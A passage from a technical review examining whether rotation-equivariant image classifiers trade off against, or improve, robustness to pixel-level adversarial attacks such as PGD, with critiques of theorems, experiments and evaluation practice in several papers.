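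The rotation curve averages over random angles, while the noise curve comes from a search for the worst case. Neither measures whether the labels are correct, so a network that gave every image the same label would score 100% on both. Kamath and colleagues chose these measures so that all the curves start at the same point, and they report that accuracy follows similar trends.

Counting an image as robust when the attack leaves its predicted label unchanged probably doesn't create the observed loss of robustness. PGD raises the loss for the correct class, so an image that the network already misclassifies will usually stay misclassified, often with the same label, in which case it counts as robust. This favours less accurate networks, which on CIFAR-10 are the ones trained on wide rotations, yet those networks appeared less robust.

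### How PGD robustness falls

The ordinary VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 images at all angles changed its predictions less often under large rotations than the one trained on rotations of up to 60 degrees. But its robustness to PGD at ε = 2/255 fell by more than 50%, and the 60-degree network remained more robust. On MNIST, the ordinary network's accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.3 fell from about 65% without rotation training to 20% with training at all angles. Kamath and colleagues saw the same trend in the p4 networks and when they widened the range of shifts.

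They also used DeepFool to estimate the distance from each test image to the nearest point where its predicted label changes. For the ordinary MNIST network, the average distance fell from about 5 to below 4 as the range of training rotations widened. It also fell for p4 networks. Dumont and colleagues had not reported this distance for their DeepFool attacks.

The size of the MNIST effect is doubtful. An accuracy of 65% is high for a network with no defence against noise, since Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack caused an error rate of 89.4% on an MNIST network with ε = 0.25. Forty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the allowed interval at ε = 0.3 is up to 0.6 wide, so the attack may have ended before reaching the most damaging perturbation. If a stronger attack reduced both networks' accuracy to near zero at this ε, the 45-point difference would disappear. The direction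 of the effect is more credible than its size because the DeepFool distances don't depend on that step size.

Kamath and colleagues do not say whether p4 networks do better or worse than ordinary ones at the same training range. They report only that the trade-off exists in both, and none of their tables includes a p4 network. Their experiments show that a p4 architecture does not prevent the trade-off, but they do not establish whether the architecture alone raises or lowers accuracy under PGD, which is the subject of later claims about equivariance and pixel noise. Even a clear gap would be hard to interpret when one network has four times as many response maps.

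Exact symmetry gives no reason to expect a gap in either direction. A quarter turn moves the pixel changes without altering their size, so noise that fools an exactly p4-invariant network on an upright image will, once rotated, fool it on the rotated image too. The maximum fooling rate could be high or low, but, as Kamath and colleagues point out, it must be the same for the original and the transformed images.

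Rotation training changes more than the network's invariance. The noise attack used upright test images, which resemble fewer of the training images as the rotation range grows. Two thirds of the training images are within 20 degrees of upright with rotations of up to 30 degrees, but only one in nine is with rotations of up to 180 degrees. Clean accuracy also fell, from 92.89% to 85.00% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and if upright images are harder for the network to classify, they may well lie closer to its decision boundary. Nearest-neighbour interpolation also adds jagged edges, which could change the filters the network learns.

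A useful control would be a rotation-trained network with the same clean accuracy as one trained without rotations. Gandikota and colleagues came close to producing one by training with mixed interpolation. If inputs still lay closer to the rotation-trained network's decision boundary, the case that invariance reduces L-infinity robustness would be stronger.

### What adversarial training does to rotation accuracy

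Kamath and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training networks against PGD with increasing ε and then randomly rotating and shifting the test images. The rate of invariance fell as ε rose on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also fell with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked version, much as Yang and colleagues did for rotations. All the adversarially trained networks were ordinary ones, so these results provide no evidence for this half of the claim in p4 networks.

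The loss is small when measured by accuracy. The table compares ordinary training with PGD training at ε = 8/255, both without rotated training images. "Rotated" means accuracy averaged over random rotations through the full circle, and all values are percentages.

| Dataset and network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, PGD training | Rotated, ordinary | Rotated, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 92.89 | 80.08 | 33.99 | 33.07 |
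| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 94.44 | 83.72 | 35.35 | 33.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 74.93 | 56.27 | 20.27 | 19.44 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 11 to 19 points on upright images and by less than 2 on rotated ones. For VGG16, the difference on rotated images is about as large as the variation between runs. These networks were not trained on rotated images and had low accuracy on them even before adversarial training, so they are a poor test of whether noise robustness destroys that accuracy.

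### A theorem and the case it cannot reach

Kamath and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem about an artificial classification task, adapted from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers. The number x₀ equals y with probability p, which is at least 1/2, and −y otherwise. The others are mostly noise:

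x_t = 2c_t y/√d + (random noise with variance 1),

where c is a fixed list of +1s and −1s. A single x_t reveals almost nothing about the label, but the sign of Σ c_t x_t matches it about 97.7% of the time.

A rotation shifts x₁ to x_d cyclically by a multiple of m places, while x₀, like the centre pixel of an image, stays in place. Setting m = d/4 gives the four quarter turns. Kamath and colleagues prove that the best classifier for unshifted examples, which is at least 97% accurate on them, is at most 85% accurate on shifted ones when p is close to 1/2. Their proof uses too small a variance, and the correct variance lowers the 85% maximum to about 69%.

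The noise attacker may change each number by up to 4/√d. When d is large, this is too small to reverse the sign of x₀ but exactly enough to reverse the average of each x_t, making the weak features of a +1 example look like those of a −1 example. A classifier can therefore rely on x₀, which noise cannot reverse but which is right only with probability p, or on the weak features, which are right more often when there is no attack.

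Let A be the classifier's accuracy under the worst noise and S its accuracy under a random shift. The theorem in the published paper is equivalent to

A ≤ 1 − ((1 − p)/p) · S.

The inequality is correct, but one step of the proof needs a better reason. *Can we have it all?* justifies moving from unshifted to shifted examples by noting that a shift only permutes the coordinates. That argument fails if the classifier treats shifted examples differently. The step still holds because the attacker can give unshifted examples the same distribution as shifted ones by adding or subtracting 4/√d at the right coordinates.

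This imitation has a consequence that Kamath and colleagues do not draw. Since the attacker can reproduce every shift, and can also leave the example alone, accuracy under the worst noise cannot exceed accuracy under a random shift, so A ≤ S. Putting this into the theorem gives

A ≤ 1 − ((1 − p)/p) · A, and therefore A ≤ p.

The classifier that outputs the sign of x₀ reaches A = p. It is also invariant to every shift, so S = p. In this task, the most noise-robust classifier possible is fully rotation-invariant.

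A trade-off begins only when the classifier uses the weak features to raise S above p. A shift accuracy of 95% lowers the ceiling on A from 90% to 89.4% if p = 0.9, and from 60% to 36.7% if p = 0.6. The forced loss is therefore large only when the robust feature predicts the label poorly. The same inequality holds if S is accuracy on unshifted examples, which is the older result of Tsipras and colleagues. The conflict is therefore between noise robustness and accuracy in general. This inequality does not contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, which concerns natural accuracy and spatial robustness.

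The preprint of February 2021 contains a different version. Suppose the classifier's accuracy under every allowed noise attack is at least 1 − η. Then, according to Kamath and colleagues,

(1 − m/d)(1 − η) ≤ S ≤ 1 − (m/d)(1 − ηp/(1 − p)).

As p approaches 1/2 and η approaches 0, both sides approach 1 − m/d, which is one half when m = d/2. They conclude that a highly noise-robust classifier does no better than guessing on rotated inputs.

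That limit cannot occur because A is at most p, so η is at least 1 − p, which approaches 1/2 as p does. With p = η = 1/2 and m = d/2, the formula puts S between 25% and 75%. No classifier in this limit is highly robust to noise, so the theorem gives no result about highly robust classifiers there. The supplement to the published paper repeats both the formula and the remark about the limit.

Another weakness of the upper bound is that it doesn't restrict accuracy on rotated examples. One of the d/m equally likely shifts is no shift, and the proof limits accuracy only on the unshifted examples, allowing 100% on all the others. The parameter m is the spacing between the rotations, not the size of the largest one, so m = d/4 allows four rotations and m = d/2 allows only two, 0 and 180 degrees. The bound falls as m grows because unrotated examples make up more of the average. It therefore doesn't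 support the preprint's statement that spatial robustness degrades for a larger range of transformations.

The published paper's main text leaves this version out. The preprint said it is "not possible to have both" kinds of robustness in a given model, and the published paper changed this to "not always possible".

### When the robust feature can move

A conflict does arise if the attacker can move x₀. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses almost the same task but arranges the numbers as pixels on a grid. All the weak features have the same average, αy/√d for some constant α, so exchanging them makes no difference. The strong feature x₀ has average y and variance 1/α². A rotation or shift can move it to any of N positions. For whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, N = 7 × 7 = 49.

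A classifier that reads x₀ at its usual position withstands noise but fails once the attacker moves that feature away. One that ignores all N positions withstands every move, but it has only the weak features left, and noise of size 2α/√d reverses those. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for every classifier the average of the two worst-case error rates is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N),

where the last term shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √N. Guessing gives an average error of 1/2, so for large N no classifier does much better.

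A compromise shows where the square root comes from. A classifier could add up all 49 positions, so it no longer matters which one holds the strong feature x₀. If the weak features are small enough to ignore, the sum has a mean of +1 or −1, but noise from the other 48 pixels gives it a standard deviation of about 7, so its sign is right only about 56% of the time.

Tramèr and Boneh consider the worst-case move, whereas Kamath and colleagues consider a random one. The more important difference between the tasks is where the robust information is. If it stays at the centre, one rule can withstand both attacks, but if the attacker can hide it among pixels that look the same, no rule withstands both well. Photographs contain features that survive both attacks, such as a large dark shape on a light background, so experiments are needed to measure how strongly the two kinds of robustness conflict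 on real images. Tramèr and Boneh warn that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

### How shift invariance can shrink the margin

Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, make a geometric argument about invariance itself. Their example uses two grey images with a dot in the same place, white in one and black in the other, where grey is 0, white is +1 and black is −1. A classifier that uses only the dot's pixel tolerates any change smaller than 1.

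If a linear classifier, which adds up the pixels with fixed weights, must give the same output wherever the dot is, all its weights must be equal. It can then use only the total brightness, which is +1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one. In an image of 784 pixels, lowering every pixel by slightly more than 1/784 makes the total for the white dot negative, so requiring invariance makes the classifier's L-infinity margin 784 times smaller.

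Singla and colleagues connect this to neural networks by showing that, in simple cases like this one, infinitely wide networks learn linear boundaries. The loss of margin depends on that linearity, because shift invariance itself permits a large margin here. For example, a nonlinear classifier that takes the sign of the sum of the brightest and darkest pixel values is also invariant to every shift. Under noise of size ε, the sum for the white-dot image is still at least 1 − 2ε, so the label stays the same for any ε below 1/2.

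The example suggests that rotation invariance reduces robustness less than shift invariance does. Quarter turns alone can put an off-centre dot in only four places, so a linear classifier has to spread its weight over four pixels, and its margin falls from 1 to 1/4. If the classifier is already invariant to all shifts, adding quarter turns doesn't reduce its margin, because total brightness doesn't change under rotation. In this example, an ordinary convolutional network whose output is shift-invariant would therefore have the same margin as its p4 version. The example gives a reason why shift invariance might reduce robustness to noise, but not why a p4 network should be less robust than an ordinary one.

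### Training against noise and rotation together

The theoretical examples do not show how much of both kinds of robustness one network can have on photographs. Kamath and colleagues tested this by combining PGD training with random rotations in several ways. The table gives accuracy in percent for an ordinary VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, with PGD at ε = 8/255 on upright images and random rotations of up to ±180°. An arrow means one kind of training followed the other.

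| Training | Clean | PGD | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89 | 0.05 | 33.99 |
| Rotations | 85.00 | 0.00 | 83.78 |
| PGD | 80.08 | 44.88 | 33.07 |
| PGD → rotations | 85.46 | 0.00 | 83.99 |
| Rotations → PGD | 81.03 | 45.80 | 33.19 |
| PGD on rotated images | 54.60 | 32.79 | 53.69 |
| Curriculum | 64.96 | 36.01 | 61.41 |
| Rotations → curriculum | 66.58 | 37.16 | 63.04 |

Networks trained on noise and rotation in sequence kept only the robustness they had learned last. Training on both at the same time preserved some robustness to each but greatly reduced clean accuracy. Without any PGD training, both networks had essentially zero accuracy at 8/255, so the robustness that rotation training removed in the earlier curves was robustness to much fainter noise.

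The curriculum method, CuSP, starts with easier examples. It attacks randomly rotated training images with PGD and increases both the range of rotations and ε each time the learning rate drops. In the version shown, the range grows from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees and ε from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. The increases come after 75 and 90 of the 120 epochs, so the network trains on the strongest noise only in the last quarter.

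Most of the gain in clean and rotated accuracy comes from increasing ε gradually. When training included all rotations from the start and only ε increased, the network reached 62.17% accuracy on clean images, 33.63% under PGD and 61.07% under rotation. When ε was fixed at 8/255 and only the rotation range widened, it reached 58.08%, 35.57% and 55.54%. Dropping the learning rate at epochs 50 and 100 also raised the accuracy of ordinary joint training by about 3 points on clean and rotated images.

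The best combined network in the table is almost 8 points behind the PGD specialist under noise and 21 points behind the rotation specialist under rotation. The curriculum reduces the conflict but does not remove it. A stronger attack would not change the comparison much. When the experimenters increased PGD from 10 steps to 100, accuracy fell by less than 2 points for both the PGD-trained network and the one also trained on rotated images. They did not try gradient-free attacks.

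Some of the drop in PGD accuracy comes from a drop in clean accuracy, which the attack success rate excludes. The table gives this rate in percent, calculated from the clean and PGD accuracies, for networks trained against noise with and without full rotation.

| Training and network | Upright training images | Rotated training images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 44 | 40 |
| PGD, ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 43 | 42 |
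| PGD, ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 59 | 62 |
| TRADES, VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 41 | 52 |
| TRADES, ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 38 | 47 |
| TRADES, ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 51 | 58 |

On CIFAR-10, adding rotations to PGD training left the attack success rate almost unchanged or slightly lower. The rate for the VGG16 curriculum networks was 44 to 45%, about the same as for the network trained against noise alone. Nearly all of their remaining deficit under PGD therefore comes from lower accuracy on clean images. With TRADES, adding rotations raised the attack success rate by 6 to 11 points, so the networks did become easier to fool on images they classified correctly without an attack. The conflict between noise robustness and rotation training thus depends partly on the training method.

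Built-in symmetry might reduce the loss of clean accuracy in joint training, as pooling over quarter turns seemed to do in Gandikota and colleagues' experiments. Kamath and colleagues used only networks without rotation symmetry in their joint training, so the natural next test would be the most promising combination, a p4 or pooled network trained by PGD on rotated images.

All the rotation accuracies here are averages, and Gandikota and colleagues' full-circle tests suggest that worst-case accuracies would be far lower. Tramèr and Boneh did train against damaging rotations and shifts. For each training image, they generated one example with noise and one with a rotation and shift, then trained on both or only the more damaging one. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the more damaging example usually had 5 to 10% more error against each attack than a network trained against that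 attack alone.

An attacker can combine noise and rotation. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for linear classifiers in their toy task, mixing weaker versions of both attacks can do more damage than using the better one at full strength, and they found the same in networks trained on real data. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) also tested combined attacks and found that alternating between kinds of training was critical for balancing them. Its best method, a version of TRADES trained on all the attacks, still did worse than the specialised networks in every setting except when the attacker combined noise with a rotation and shift.

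## Claims that equivariance alone resists pixel-level attacks

Training a network against both noise and rotation lowers its accuracy on clean images. An architecture that resisted noise without such training would avoid that loss, and two groups have reported evidence that rotation-equivariant networks resist noise in this way. Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification*, tested steerable networks on noisy images and against attacks that change a single pixel. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, made the stronger claim that a p4 network trained only on clean images was nearly as accurate under PGD as an ordinary network with adversarial training.

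A short calculation shows how symmetry could help. Let h(x) be an ordinary network's score gap between the correct class and a rival, and suppose a designer makes it invariant by averaging over the four quarter turns:

f(x) = ¼ [ h(x) + h(R₉₀x) + h(R₁₈₀x) + h(R₂₇₀x) ].

The gradient of f is the average of four gradients, one from each copy. If the network is equally confident about all four copies but their gradients point in unrelated directions, the gap stays the same and the average gradient is about half as long, so an attacker needs roughly twice as much noise. Averaging gives no gain if the four gradients point in the same direction.

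### Noise and one-pixel attacks on galaxy images

Galaxies have no upright direction, so rotation symmetry suits them. Pandya and colleagues used Galaxy10 DECals, a set of 17,736 colour images in ten classes. They trained steerable networks for the rotation groups C_1 to C_16 and for D_1 to D_16, which add mirror reflections, and an ordinary network of nearly the same design. They trained all the networks on randomly rotated, shifted and cropped images.

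On 3,542 randomly rotated test images, the D_16 network was 95.22% accurate and the ordinary network 84.84%. When random noise equal to 50% of each image's total signal was added, the D_16 network's accuracy fell to 89.67% and the ordinary network's to 66.43%. At 75% noise, the D_4 network was the most accurate at 65.47%, compared with 16.12% for the ordinary network.

These are average-case results, since nobody chose the noise to cause errors. Symmetry cannot account for all of the difference, because a C_1 network also outperformed the ordinary network without noise and at 25% noise. The group C_1 contains only the rotation by 0 degrees, so this network has no rotation symmetry. Pandya and colleagues suggest that even this minimal equivariance constraint helps, but for a rotation by 0 degrees, Weiler and Cesa's condition on the filters becomes k(x) = k(x), which every filter satisfies.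 The steerable software may help in another way, for example by building every filter from smooth patterns. The C_1 network is therefore a better baseline than the ordinary one for measuring the effect of symmetry.

A one-pixel attack may change one pixel by any amount. Here the attacker started with 400 candidate changes per image and evolved them over 200 generations, keeping those that came closest to causing an error. The search doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. The table gives the percentage of test images on which the attack caused an error.

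| Symmetry | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_N, rotations only | 3.60 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 2.35 | 3.15 |
| D_N, rotations and reflections | 2.20 | 1.75 | 2.05 | 2.31 | not tested |

The attack fooled the ordinary network on 3.60% of the images, the same share as for C_1, so the steerable software alone made no visible difference. Adding half turns cut the number of images that fooled the network from about 128 to 67. This drop is the study's best evidence that symmetry reduces vulnerability to changes in pixel values.

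However, the benefit did not grow with group size. C_16 contains all the rotations in C_2 and C_4, but its network was fooled more often than the C_2 and C_4 networks, and on only about 16 fewer images than the C_1 network. Pandya and colleagues report one attack result per group, so variation between training runs could explain some of these differences. One-pixel results are also a poor guide to robustness against L-infinity noise, which changes thousands of values slightly instead of one pixel greatly.

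### PGD accuracy without adversarial training

Wang and colleagues tested L-infinity noise directly. They built networks with 4 or 10 convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, combining ordinary, p4 and scale-equivariant layers. A scale-equivariant layer resizes the image by several factors, applies the same filters to each copy and returns the results to a common size.

In the parallel design, the image enters an ordinary branch and one or two equivariant branches. The network then concatenates their feature maps and continues with ordinary layers. A weighted version instead adds the maps together using learned weights. The cascaded design places ordinary and equivariant layers one after another. Wang and colleagues also built networks in which every convolution is p4-equivariant.

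The table gives accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 in percent, from the paper and from the slides in which Wang and colleagues presented it.

| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4 layers | 3.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, 10 layers | 11.0 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Fully p4, 4 layers | 52.2 | 15.9 | 7.0 |
| Fully p4, 10 layers | 64.96 | 37.80 | 12.46 |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 67.0 | 42.1 | – |

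At ε = 0.03, the ten-layer p4 network was 52.37% accurate and the adversarially trained network was 54.0%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise level is almost equal to 8/255, where Kamath and colleagues' ordinary networks had essentially no accuracy.

These results are far more favourable than earlier ones. Dumont and colleagues found no significant protection against FGSM and DeepFool, and Kamath and colleagues found that p4 networks became less resistant to PGD as the range of training rotations widened. PGD reduced the ordinary ten-layer network's accuracy to 11.0% at ε = 0.01, but it took ten times as much noise to reduce the p4 network's accuracy to 12.46%. The calculation for averaging over four orientations predicts a factor of at most about two. It covers a single averaging step in an otherwise unchanged network, so training or repeated averaging could have a larger effect,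 but a factor of ten needs another explanation.

Wang and colleagues believe that the benefit of symmetry accumulates across layers, because their deeper p4 network was more robust than the shallower one. They say ordinary networks, by contrast, often become more vulnerable with depth. In their own tests, however, the ordinary network's robustness at ε = 0.01 also rose, from 3.03% with four layers to 11.0% with ten.

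### Robustness that does not follow the symmetry

At ε = 0.01, the parallel network with rotation and scale branches reached 64.82% accuracy, almost the same as the fully p4 network's 64.96%. The parallel network has only a few equivariant layers at the start, and its output isn't guaranteed to be invariant because its ordinary branch and later ordinary layers can respond differently to an upright and a rotated image. If exact symmetry protected the network, the fully p4 design should do noticeably better.

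The weighted network had the same three branches, yet its accuracy was below 15% under FGSM and close to zero under PGD at the higher noise levels. The only stated difference between it and the parallel network is how they combine the branches. Wang and colleagues suggest that the parallel network preserves more varied features by keeping the maps separate. If so, the variety or number of features, rather than symmetry, could explain the robustness. A parallel network with several ordinary branches of the same total size would test this.

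An experiment on CIFAR-100 suggests the same thing. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, the ordinary network was 2.49% accurate. Adding a rotation branch raised accuracy to 24.72%, adding a scale branch raised it to 21.34%, and adding both raised it to 29.62%. The scale branch did nearly as well as the rotation branch, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the main theorem about gradients does not cover scaling.

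They also attacked networks on CIFAR-10C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness. The table gives the mean accuracy (%) under attack.

| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.28 | 1.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Parallel, rotation | 13.59 | 3.28 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Parallel, rotation and scale | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
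| Weighted, rotation and scale | 3.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cascaded | 2.76 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the parallel network with a rotation branch did better than the ordinary network. The other three did worse, including the rotation-and-scale network, which was the most robust of the five designs on clean CIFAR-10 images. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which claims that the models consistently improve robustness on all three datasets.

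The size of the fall in accuracy is hard to explain. If the CIFAR-10C table describes ten-layer networks under PGD, corruption lowered accuracy at ε = 0.01 by about 4 points for the ordinary network and 62 for the rotation-and-scale network. Even on images with altered brightness, where objects usually remain easy to recognise, the rotation-and-scale network was only 8.38% accurate, compared with 14.79% for the ordinary network. Wang and colleagues do not name the attack or the network depth for this table. A difference in either, or in how the two experiments scaled the pixel values, could explain the fall.

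### Equal gradients need not be small

The theoretical argument starts from the score gap m(x) between the predicted class and a rival. If noise changes each pixel value by at most ε, it can lower the gap by at most εL, where L is the largest value of

Σ_i |∂m/∂x_i|

at any image within reach of the noise. The prediction is therefore safe from that rival if ε < m(x)/L. This has the same form as the bound for rotation, with L in place of K.

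Wang and colleagues prove that an equivariant network's gradients have equal size at every image in an orbit. This is correct for an invariant p4 classifier, because a quarter turn only rearranges the entries of the gradient. But gradients of equal size can all be large. The total-brightness classifier from Singla and colleagues' dot example is exactly invariant to quarter turns and has the same gradient at every image, so its gradients are as smooth as possible. Such faint noise still fools it because its gap is only 1 while L is 784.

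The proof also replaces L, the largest gradient anywhere within the attacker's reach, with the gradient at x. The theorem doesn't justify this step, because the symmetry relates x only to its three rotated copies, not to the slightly noisy versions of x, where the gradient may be much larger.

For an exactly p4-invariant network, the minimum amount of noise needed to change the prediction is the same for an image and its 90-degree rotations, because the attacker can rotate the noise along with the image. In an ordinary network, some orientations may be easier to attack than others, so invariance could help against an attacker who can both rotate an image and add noise. But invariance doesn't determine how large the minimum is.

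Even the equality depends on exact symmetry. Edixhoven and colleagues had shown that changing the input size by one pixel can remove that symmetry, and Wang and colleagues do not report measuring their networks' equivariance error. They also do not mention pooling over orientations at the end of the fully p4 network. Without that pooling, the class scores need not be invariant.

### What CLEVER can establish

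Wang and colleagues express their theory in terms of CLEVER, which stands for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. For each rival class j, it divides the score gap by the largest gradient near the image, then takes the smallest result:

CLEVER score = min_j m_j(x) / L_j.

No one can check the gradient at every nearby image, so the program estimates L_j. It records the gradients at many random points around x and uses extreme value statistics to estimate their maximum. If a gap is 3 and the estimated maximum is 100, the score is 0.03. But if the true maximum is 300, in a region the sampling missed, the calculation guarantees safety only up to 0.01.

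A CLEVER score therefore estimates a lower bound. The estimate can be too high, so it cannot certify that an image is safe. If a network's outputs were flat almost everywhere and changed in steep, narrow steps, nearly all the samples would have a gradient close to zero and the CLEVER score would be very large, even though a small change in the image could cross a step and change the label. Wang and colleagues call the bounds certified and say that equivariance makes them tighter, but they report no CLEVER scores for any of their networks.

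They report the maximum invariant perturbation, which they describe as the largest change a network tolerates without altering its prediction. For one image it was 0.16 for the ordinary network and 0.44 for a parallel network, and for another it was 0.05 and 0.15. However, the robustness of an image depends on the smallest change that alters the prediction, which this measure doesn't capture. For example, a network that ignores one corner of the image would tolerate any change there, but small changes elsewhere could still alter its prediction.

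### How few directions an orbit covers

Another theorem splits noise into components along the orbit and perpendicular to it. According to Wang and colleagues, an equivariant network's gradient barely changes along the orbit but changes much more in the other directions.

The rotations in p4 are quarter turns, so an image's orbit under them consists of at most four separate images, with no direction along the orbit. An attacker limited to faint noise therefore cannot move gradually from one image to the next, and the symmetry leaves all of the noise unconstrained.

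Continuous rotation initially changes an image's pixel values along a single direction. A network that is exactly invariant to every rotation cannot respond to an infinitesimal change in that direction. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the attacker still has 3,071 independent directions to choose from. Removing the rotation direction from random noise shortens the noise by only about 0.02% on average. Invariance to horizontal and vertical shifts would remove two more directions.

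The theorem also fails for the total-brightness classifier, whose gradient is constant. The gradient's change at right angles to the orbit is zero, so it can't be larger than the change along the orbit. Where the theorem holds, it counts against the conclusion because, according to the proof, equivariance doesn't constrain how the gradient varies off the orbit, where nearly all pixel noise lies.

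Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, distinguish robustness, which usually means a nearly constant prediction under small changes to the input, from equivariance, which concerns transformations that can change the input a great deal without altering its meaning. For example, rotating a photograph by 90 degrees may change almost every pixel value by far more than any L-infinity attack would allow.

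### How to detect gradient masking

The theory does not explain the high PGD accuracy, but the measurements could still be right. Training a p4 network might produce robust features for reasons the theorems don't cover. Alternatively, PGD may have failed to find errors that exist.

Gradient masking can make a network look more robust than it is. For example, multiplying all of a network's class scores by a very large number leaves every predicted label the same. But on inputs the network classifies correctly, the probability of the correct class becomes so close to 1 that the computed gradient of the loss can round to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and can miss adversarial examples that still exist.

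*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists signs that an attack is relying on misleading gradients. The table compares these signs with the results for the ten-layer p4 network.

| Warning sign | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | Absent: PGD did more damage than FGSM at every ε |
| Larger noise does not help the attacker | Absent: accuracy fell from 64.96% to 12.46% |
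| Unlimited noise leaves some images correct | Not tested |
| Attacks without access to gradients beat PGD | Not tested |
| Random sampling finds errors that gradients miss | Not tested |

Nothing here demonstrates gradient masking, and two of the signs are clearly absent. Checking for the other three requires attacks that Wang and colleagues did not run, since they used only FGSM and PGD. Testing unlimited noise would be easy. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image the same shade of grey. All images would then get the same label, so accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten equally large classes could be no higher than 10%. If PGD left accuracy above 10%, the attack would have failed.

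PGD can also be too weak without any masking if it takes too few steps or its steps are too small. The paper does not give the number of steps, step size or number of random restarts, although according to its checklist it discloses everything needed to reproduce the main results. Other researchers could use the public code linked in the paper to determine these settings and repeat the attack with more steps.

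The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy on the p4 network grew from 8 points at ε = 0.01 to 22 at 0.05 and 32 at 0.10. For the adversarially trained network, it was 15 points at 0.05. The gradient at the original image was thus a worse guide to the most damaging noise for the p4 network than for the adversarially trained one, which suggests that PGD may need more steps against the p4 network. The ordinary network's near-zero accuracy shows only that PGD was strong enough for that network.

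The strength of the attack also depends on how the pixel values are scaled. Many programs divide them by their standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If ε = 0.03 applies to the scaled values, the actual change is about 0.0075, or 2/255 instead of 8/255. The p4 network's high accuracy would then be less surprising, but its lead over the ordinary network would remain if both used the same scale. Wang and colleagues do not state the scale. They also do not report accuracy on unattacked images, which is needed to calculate an attack success rate.

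*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to report clean accuracy and all attack settings, to check that more steps do not strengthen the attack, and to try transferred and gradient-free attacks. AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) is now a standard minimum test. It combines two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, an attack that minimizes the size of the change, and a gradient-free random search. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) still used AutoAttack as the baseline when testing a new attack on 105 robust models.

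Researchers also expect unusual defences to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (2023) tested its method against two. The method transforms an image, runs an existing network on each version and checks whether the predictions match once the transformation is undone. Clean images usually pass this check and attacked images do not, so the method adjusts an attacked image until the predictions agree. This raised accuracy under attack by up to 15 points on four large datasets, and it still helped under both adaptive attacks.

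That defence works because ordinary networks are only approximately equivariant. In an exactly equivariant network, the predictions match for every image, including attacked ones, so checking them would give no information for transformations in the group. The 15-point gain is therefore evidence for testing equivariance at inference, not for building it into the layers.

### Transferred attacks on an equivariant quantum classifier

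An attacker can attack a network without using its gradients by training a substitute on similar data, running PGD on the substitute and passing the altered images to the target. Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman (2026) tested a rotation-equivariant quantum classifier this way in *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning*. The classifier encodes an image in the state of a set of quantum bits.

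The program samples the brightness at equally spaced points around concentric rings. Rotating the image by one step moves every ring's samples one place along and leaves the classifier's output unchanged. Krumtünger and colleagues worked out that such a classifier can use the average brightness of each ring and how brightness varies around and between the rings, but not the absolute angle of anything in the image.

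To find out which of these features mattered, they trained the classifier on altered images and tested it on unaltered ones. They either shuffled the samples within each ring, which preserves the ring averages but destroys most other structure, or subtracted the averages. On MNIST digits without the 9, accuracy fell from 84% to 59% after shuffling and to 71% after subtraction. On a two-class task from CIFAR, it fell from 76% to 70% after shuffling and to 67% after subtraction, so the averages mattered more than the other structure on that task.

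Classifiers trained on shuffled images were consistently less robust to transferred attacks than those trained on unaltered images, while those trained without ring averages were substantially more robust. Even a linear substitute model produced effective attacks. Krumtünger and colleagues conclude that equivariance alone does not guarantee robustness, because a classifier limited to rotation-invariant features can still rely on brittle ones. Ring averages resemble total brightness in the dot example because noise that brightens a whole ring by ε raises its average by ε, and no rotation cancels this increase.

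Removing the ring averages from the classifier's final measurement improved robustness to attacks from all four kinds of substitute and preserved clean accuracy better than adversarial training did. The removal did not change the symmetry, so the difference came from the features the classifier used.

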